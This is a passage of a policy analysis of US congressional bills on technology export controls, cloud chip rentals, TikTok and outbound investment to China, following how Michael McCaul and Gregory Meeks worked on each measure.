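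The House never voted on the ENFORCE Act. LegiScan's *US HB8315* lists no action after the committee vote and gives no reason. The bill's sponsors were eight Republicans and four Democrats, including Meeks, so a shortage of votes is an unlikely explanation. House leaders brought up the Remote Access Security Act in September, and it relied on almost the same list of AI dangers, so they did not object to the general idea. Opposition from software companies and civil liberties groups may have stalled the ENFORCE Act by making it a riskier candidate for the fast-track procedure that the House uses for uncontroversial bills. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025.

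Later that month, BIS relied on the existing ECRA to do part of what the bill was meant to allow. A rule published on 15 January added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the Commerce Control List. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, except those whose developers had published the weights.

The rule is good evidence that BIS thought it already had the power to control exports of model weights. ECRA covers software and technology, and weights plausibly count as one or the other. The committee was right that a company could sell a model to China without a licence in 2024, but largely because BIS had not yet written a rule requiring one. McCaul's prediction about open-source models also proved correct in this case, although BIS chose that outcome.

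No court ruled on the rule, so the authority behind it remained untested. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Explicit authority from Congress would have made any future rule harder to challenge. The case for legislation was stronger on Americans' work abroad, which the rule did not address. ECRA lets the President restrict such work only when it supports listed purposes, such as weapons of mass destruction and foreign military or intelligence services.

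### Renting chips outside China

A Chinese company could train an AI model on Nvidia chips that it cannot legally import by using them remotely. If a data-centre owner in Malaysia bought the chips lawfully and rented out time on them, the company's engineers could log in from Shanghai, upload their data, train the model and download the finished weights. Because the chips would never enter China, nobody would have exported them there under BIS's rules.

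BIS's position went back to 2009, when it advised that a company supplying computing power is not the exporter of what a customer makes with it. In 2014 it added that using software online without downloading it is not an export of that software. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) notes that BIS gave this advice for particular cases and did not intend it as a full set of rules for cloud computing. The advice became much more important in 2022, when BIS began restricting physical shipments of the most powerful AI chips.

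Mike Lawler, a New York Republican on the committee, wrote the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 8152) to let BIS regulate such rentals. The version that passed the House, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2024), defined remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item on the Commerce Control List and under American jurisdiction, wherever the item was. The use counted only if it "may pose a serious risk" to American national security or foreign policy. The main example was training an AI model with any of the three dangerous abilities that the ENFORCE Act listed. Other examples were the use of certain quantum computers and hacking tools.

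Under that test, a Chinese retailer renting chips to improve its product recommendations would probably not need a licence, while a laboratory training a model that could plan cyberattacks might need one. But a data-centre owner may not know what a customer is training, and the definition did not specify who would judge the risk. BIS would have had to settle both points in its regulations.

The bill would only have given the executive branch the power to impose controls. Lawler overstated its effect when he told the House that once it became law "all exports of chips, including through the cloud, will be prohibited" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2024).

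The committee adjusted the bill's scope in response to comments from the Biden administration, and the House passed it by voice vote on 9 September 2024. The Senate referred it to the Banking Committee the next day and took no further action before the Congress ended.

Lawler introduced a successor, H.R. 2683, in April 2025. The committee, now chaired by the Florida Republican Brian Mast, approved it 51–0 that month, and the full House passed it 369–22 on 12 January 2026. The new version drops the examples of dangerous uses and the requirement that an item be on the Commerce Control List. It lets the Commerce Secretary decide whether a use could pose a serious risk. This settles who decides, but it could also let BIS regulate remote use of far more than AI chips. According to the trade lawyer Scott Wise, cloud companies have spent nearly twenty years building their compliance systems on the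 understanding that renting out computing power is not an export.

In the Senate, two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a companion bill, S. 3519, in December 2025. It keeps a list of dangerous uses and adds to it surveillance that would undermine human rights. Latham & Watkins gave the legislation "a fair chance" of becoming law, but in March 2026 the House bill was still before the Banking Committee. In late June, the campaign group FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass the legislation (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

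The day after that endorsement, Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a more modest measure, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). The reports could help BIS find suspicious customers but would not let it require a licence.

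### Four bills on licensing decisions

McCaul took up several of the review's complaints at a markup on 13 December 2023, six days after publishing the review. The committee approved three of the bills below at that markup and H.R. 7151 later in the Congress.

| Bill | Problem | Remedy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 6602 | The chair of the Operating Committee could overrule most of the agencies in a licensing dispute | Majority votes in specified disputes, with the chair breaking ties | Committee approved it 43–0; not enacted |
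| H.R. 7151 | Only BIS could decide when a proposed Entity List change went to a vote | Commerce, State, Defense or Energy could each put a change to a vote | Committee approved it; not enacted |
| H.R. 6614 | Congress had to ask for data on licences for listed companies | Regular reports, every 90 days in the committee's description | Committee approved it; a successor became law in 2025 |
| H.R. 5613 | Agencies kept separate lists of sanctioned or restricted companies without checking them against one another | Each agency would have to consider companies that another had listed | Committee approved it 43–0; not enacted |

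Negotiation with Democrats narrowed H.R. 6602. The bill, sponsored by Georgia Republican Rich McCormick, applied majority voting to disputes over jet engines, commercial satellites, emerging technologies and countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Meeks feared that tied votes would send more cases to the appeal panel and slow licensing. The compromise let the chair, a BIS official, break ties. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Markup of Various Measures* (2025), McCormick wanted to stop the chair from siding with Commerce when the other three agencies opposed it.

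Under the compromise, the chair could still approve a licence that two of the four agencies opposed, whereas Coonen's proposal would have treated a tie as a denial.

H.R. 5613, the Sanctions List Harmonization Act, also did less than its title suggests. Its sponsor, Michael Waltz of Florida, said that it did not require any agency to add a company to its list. Agencies would notify one another of new listings, decide whether to list the same companies and explain their decisions to Congress. Meeks had objected to anything more automatic because the lists serve different purposes. He also thought that a company already facing every penalty would have little reason to change its behaviour. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the lists separate, but agencies should still check one another's lists.

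H.R. 7151 would have let agencies other than BIS start the process. The Defense Department, for example, could have forced a vote on adding a company to the Entity List even if BIS preferred to wait. The other agencies would still have had to agree to the addition.

Of the four, H.R. 6614 had the most lasting result. Its sponsor, Ronny Jackson of Texas, introduced a successor, H.R. 1316, in 2025, and President Trump signed it on 19 August. It requires BIS to report to Congress every year on applications to supply listed companies in China and certain other countries, so a future chair will not have to request the data by letter, as McCaul did. McCaul wanted the data quarterly, however, and with annual reports Congress might not learn of a bad decision until many months later.

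### Exemptions for allies and McCaul's 2026 bill

The committee also worked to loosen some controls for AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. Two of its bills removed barriers to exempting British and Australian defence trade from the State Department's arms export rules, and Congress enacted a version of the exemption in December 2023. In July 2024 the committee voted 24 to 23 for another bill, which would let such exemptions cover missile technology, according to LegiList.

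McCaul returned to licensing in 2026, after giving up the chair, with his BIS License Administration Enhancement Act (H.R. 8284), which came before the committee in April. The bill would enforce a presumption of denial for exports of sensitive technology, according to his office's *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026). His staff had asked for a firm definition of that presumption in the 2023 review.

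In his speech for the bill, however, McCaul concentrated on "is informed" letters, private notices in which BIS tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular sale. He complained that a company with a letter has to stop selling while competitors that don't know about the letter continue. He also objected that BIS can send one without hearing from the State or Defense departments. His bill would make BIS turn the letters into public rules. That would be fairer to exporters, but it could show Chinese buyers which products BIS was worried about.

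The bill would also add academic researchers and national security specialists to BIS's technical advisory committees, which McCaul said had included only industry representatives. It would require the Commerce Department to report to Congress on its most complex chip rules, including its controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of advanced AI chips.

Under Mast, the committee approved three other chip bills in 2026: the AI Overwatch Act on sales of advanced AI chips, the MATCH Act on allies' exports of chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act on tracking chips abroad, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Jim Banks's office. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to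 China* (2026). The three that senators had lined up for it did not include H.R. 8284 or the Remote Access Security Act.

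## Working with Gregory Meeks, and acting without him

Republicans outnumbered Democrats on the committee, so McCaul could get a bill approved without Meeks. But a bill approved that way was unlikely to become law, because Democrats controlled the Senate and the White House until January 2025. Meeks helped narrow some of the licensing bills and then let them through. Of two larger China bills in 2023, McCaul pushed one, the DATA Act on TikTok, through committee over Meeks's objections in March. By November, he and Meeks had written the other together, on American investment in China.

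### The DATA Act

McCaul introduced the Deterring America's Technological Adversaries Act, or DATA Act (H.R. 1153), on 24 February 2023. Its main target was TikTok, the video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. A Chinese surveillance balloon had crossed the United States weeks earlier, and McCaul called the app "a spy balloon in your phone", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul on H.R. 1153* (2023). The Trump administration had tried to ban TikTok, but courts had found that it lacked the authority, which McCaul said his bill would provide.

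The legal obstacle was the Berman amendment, the sanctions law's protection for films, publications and other information. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring America's Technological Adversaries Act* (2023) would have excluded "sensitive personal data" from this protection, which McCaul called a clarification. The change would have helped the government stop transfers of users' data to China, but it left the protection for videos in place. A court might therefore still have objected to a ban on an app used mainly to share videos.

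The bill gave the President 90 days to determine whether there were reasonable grounds to think that TikTok or ByteDance had engaged in any of several listed activities, including helping China with espionage or censorship and controlling "recommendation algorithms that are capable of manipulating content". If so, the President had to block the company's property in the United States and prohibit Americans from dealing in it. The President had to make the determination again every 180 days for three years. Separately, the Treasury had to prohibit Americans from doing business with anyone it found was knowingly passing such data to people under Chinese influence, or might do so.

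McCaul told members that the President could decide "within his discretion" whether to ban TikTok, but he also acknowledged that the sanctions were mandatory. The President would have had some discretion in judging the facts but little in deciding how to respond.

### Meeks's objections

Meeks's first complaint was that the bill was being rushed. His staff had received the text on 17 February, eleven days before the committee debated it, and the committee had held no hearing on it. McCaul replied that the two staffs had been talking all month and that he had asked for edits but received nothing substantive. Meeks said he had sent a detailed outline of what he could accept, and that nobody can negotiate over a bill without seeing it. McCaul confirmed the 17 February date, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's transcript.

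He also thought the bill was far too broad. Its sanctions extended to anyone who knowingly gave material or technological support to a sanctioned company. Meeks warned that this would catch TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, which sell chips to Chinese companies and which Washington was courting to build factories in the United States. That could happen only if the President first sanctioned their customers, which the bill's wording allowed. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, worried about Riot Games, a Chinese-owned video game company in her district. The sanctions applied only to foreign persons, and Riot is American, but blocking its owner's property in the United States could still have restricted its business.

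Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican, answered that the bill covered only companies under Communist Party control, that the President could waive sanctions and that the powers expired after five years. Her first point was wrong, because the bill also covered apps "otherwise subject to the influence of China". When David Cicilline, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked what the clause on recommendation algorithms meant, McCaul did not define it but said that President Biden's national security team had suggested it.

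On free speech, Meeks argued that China had shut out American internet companies on baseless security grounds and that the United States should not imitate it. In a statement from House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats after the vote, he criticised "the Republican instinct to ban things it fears, from books to speech". The American Civil Liberties Union also said the bill would violate free speech rights, according to Axios' *House panel advances bill that could ban TikTok*.

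Meeks offered two amendments. The first would have replaced the whole bill with a narrower one on TikTok. The administration would have considered sanctions under existing law and finished the security talks it was holding with the company through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a panel of government agencies. If TikTok then broke an agreement, Meeks's version would have let the President sanction it despite the Berman amendment's protection.

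McCaul objected that nobody knew how long CFIUS would take, and Wagner added that TikTok had no incentive to settle. Meeks's proposal did little to fix this, because its new sanctions power would apply only after TikTok signed an agreement.

The second amendment would have let the President waive sanctions "in the national interest", so that he could consider jobs and alliances. McCaul's bill required the President to certify that a waiver was "vital to the national security interests" of the country. McCaul said the administration had shown, with the Russian gas pipeline Nord Stream 2, that it could abuse the looser standard.

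Republicans rejected both amendments and approved the bill on 1 March in a 24–16 party-line vote. In May the House Foreign Affairs Committee issued its report, *Deterring America's Technological Adversaries Act* (2023), which included dissenting views. The bill went onto the House calendar the same day, the last action listed in LegiScan's *US HB1153* (2023). It expired in January 2025 without a floor vote.

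### How TikTok legislation passed

A year later, in March 2024, the Energy and Commerce Committee voted 50–0 for a bill by Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi (H.R. 7521) that gave ByteDance six months to sell TikTok's American business or face a national ban. Members had introduced it only about 48 hours earlier, according to Roll Call's *House panel votes for TikTok divestiture, curtailed data brokering*, so haste alone does not explain the party-line vote on the DATA Act. But this time members had received classified briefings, and the White House had helped develop the bill and said Biden would sign it. The bill also let ByteDance keep the app available by selling it.

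Meeks still voted against it on the House floor. He later explained that he feared officials could misuse a broad authorisation "far beyond" the debate over TikTok (Congressional Record, 2024).

McCaul contributed to the eventual law mainly by introducing the package that carried it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases "21st Century Peace through Strength Act"* (2024) credits the TikTok provision to Gallagher. McCaul's own provisions included one to transfer frozen Russian state assets to Ukraine. House leaders had bundled more than a dozen bills to win over members reluctant to support aid to Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, according to News From The States' *U.S. House tries anew to force sale or ban for TikTok*.

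The new version gave ByteDance up to nine months to sell, and the President could add 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press (2024). Meeks called the timetable more realistic. He said for the record that he understood the bill to be about one company and that its additional powers should be read narrowly. The House passed the package 360–58 on 20 April, and the Congressional Record (2024) shows that McCaul and Meeks both voted for it. Meeks's vote is weak evidence that he had changed his mind about TikTok, because the package also contained Russia and Iran measures that he wanted. Biden signed the legislation four days later. In January 2026 ByteDance moved TikTok's American business into a joint venture in which it kept just under 20 percent.

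### The investment bill they wrote together

McCaul and Meeks introduced the Preventing Adversaries from Developing Critical Capabilities Act (H.R. 6349) on 10 November 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese technology companies. Export controls can stop an American company from shipping a chip to China, but they do not stop an American investor from financing a Chinese chip designer and introducing it to customers.

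The bill built on Biden's executive order of that August, which covered Chinese semiconductors, quantum computing and AI. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Meeks Introduce Bill to Restrict Outbound Investment* (2023) explains that the bill added hypersonics and high-performance computing, and extended the restrictions to Russia, Iran and North Korea. It would also have put the programme in statute, so that a later president could not end it simply by revoking the order.

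McCaul offered a version of the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill in May 2024. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 118–36* (2024) would have the President choose technologies within the five sectors and sort them by risk. Americans could not invest in technologies that posed a "particularly acute threat". They would have to notify the government of investments in less dangerous ones within 14 days of completing a deal. If an American venture fund bought a stake in a Beijing AI start-up, for example, the deal might be illegal, reportable or unrestricted depending on what the start-up was developing.

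The rules also applied to joint ventures, new subsidiaries and some loans, and to investors who took a board seat. They exempted publicly traded shares, index funds and small passive stakes in investment funds.

That version dealt with several of the complaints Meeks had made about the DATA Act.

| | DATA Act (2023) | Investment bill (May 2024 version) |
|---|---|---|
| President's duty | Sanction any foreign person who met the bill's tests | Restrict investment in technologies the President had selected |
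| Grounds for a waiver | Vital to national security interests | In the national interest |
| New funding | None | $25 million a year for two years |
| Public comment on the rules | Not required | Required |

The waiver was the clearest concession. McCaul had rejected the same standard in February 2023 as too easy to abuse.

The committee approved the investment bill by voice vote on 29 November 2023. McCaul thanked Meeks for leading on it with him and noted that the administration and several conservative groups supported investment restrictions, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul Delivers Remarks Restricting Outbound U.S. Investment into Chinese Companies* (2023). The Senate had already voted, with more than 90 in favour, to add a related measure by John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, to its fiscal 2024 defence bill. McCaul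 and Meeks hoped that the final defence bill would include investment restrictions, but negotiators removed them. "We thought we had it done," McCaul said in January 2024, at a hearing whose witnesses he and Meeks had chosen together.

### Whole sectors or named companies

The main opposition came from Republicans on the Financial Services Committee. Its chairman, Patrick McHenry of North Carolina, preferred to sanction particular Chinese companies instead of restricting investment in whole sectors. A list of sanctioned companies is easier for investors to follow, because they can check a name without working out whether a start-up's software falls within a technical definition. It also spares harmless companies in the same sector. Because the Treasury already runs sanctions, the government would not need a new programme.

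McCaul thought a list would always be out of date, because companies on it could change their names. Peter Harrell, a former Biden White House official, told the January hearing that Americans were investing in SenseTime as early as 2017, but the government didn't understand the company's role in surveillance in Xinjiang until 2019 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Examining the Flow of U.S. Money into China's Military Might*, 2024). A rule covering AI could have applied to those early investments, when nobody had a reason to put SenseTime on a list.

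A list also depends on officials being willing to use it. McCaul and Meeks had asked the Treasury to decide whether to sanction Hikvision, a Chinese surveillance company, and the Treasury had decided against sanctions. Matthew Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to President Trump, thought targeting companies one by one was a "gargantuan" task, given how many Chinese firms use shell companies and subsidiaries.

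The sectoral approach also had a gap, because the May 2024 text let Americans buy shares in any listed Chinese AI company, even though McCaul said they should stay out of these technologies "whether it's one dollar or one billion dollars". Sanctions on that company could have stopped such purchases. Pottinger wanted Congress to cover listed shares and existing investments too, and to consider adding fields such as biotechnology. Harrell advised starting with a few sectors, because officials and companies had little experience with such rules and a much broader law might force the administration to restart its rulemaking.

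The two approaches are compatible, and Congress eventually combined them. A draft dated 16 December 2024 opened with sanctions (U.S. Congress, 2024). The file came from Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican who sat on both committees. Congressional leaders included investment restrictions in a year-end spending bill that week, but dropped them when Trump and Elon Musk opposed the wider bill.

Congress enacted the restrictions a year later, in December 2025, by including the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. The Act closely follows the McCaul–Meeks bill, covering the same five sectors and combining bans with notification. It adds Cuba and Venezuela to the four countries and puts the Treasury in charge. It also lets the President sanction companies in those countries' defence and surveillance sectors, which reflects the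 approach Financial Services had favoured. The Treasury has until March 2027 to write the regulations, so the law's effect on investment is still unknown.

### What won Meeks's support

Consultation mattered to whether Meeks supported a bill. He co-wrote the investment bill, which was debated 19 days after its introduction. He first saw the DATA Act as a finished draft, and it was debated four days after its introduction. But he also co-sponsored the ENFORCE Act, despite its breadth and a gap of only two weeks between introduction and debate.

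The discretion each bill left to the President better explains Meeks's positions. The ENFORCE Act allowed controls on AI exports without requiring them, and the investment bill let the President choose the technologies. Meeks's own bill on the surveillance balloon, which McCaul backed at the same meeting as the DATA Act, authorised sanctions but did not require them. Meeks explained in the April 2024 debate that "we lose our policy flexibility if we tie the executive branch's hands". His vote against the first TikTok sale bill shows that he did not support every grant of power to the President, particularly where speech was at stake.

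The administration's position supports the same conclusion. Biden had already restricted investment in China by executive order when Meeks and McCaul introduced their bill. On TikTok, by contrast, Meeks wanted to let the administration finish its own talks first. It was also easier for a Democrat to trust the President's discretion while Biden was in office.

Meeks's record under Trump suggests that party was only part of the explanation. In February 2026 he and Mast, McCaul's successor as chairman, wrote to the secretaries of state and commerce about chipmaking equipment. Their letter (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Chairman Mast Lead Letter*, 2026) called for allies to apply countrywide controls to the most important tools, because limits on particular Chinese buyers are too hard to enforce once a machine is in China. It noted that Dutch sales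 of advanced lithography machines to China had doubled in 2023 and again in 2024.

McCaul's staff had made much the same argument about inspections in their 2023 review. Meeks was more cautious that year about what the bureau's licensing figures showed. He also opposed the DATA Act, partly because it might punish companies in allied countries. In 2026 he still wanted to start with diplomacy, but with deadlines. The letter proposed that if allies missed them, Washington should act alone, if necessary by banning American parts in the allies' machines bound for China.
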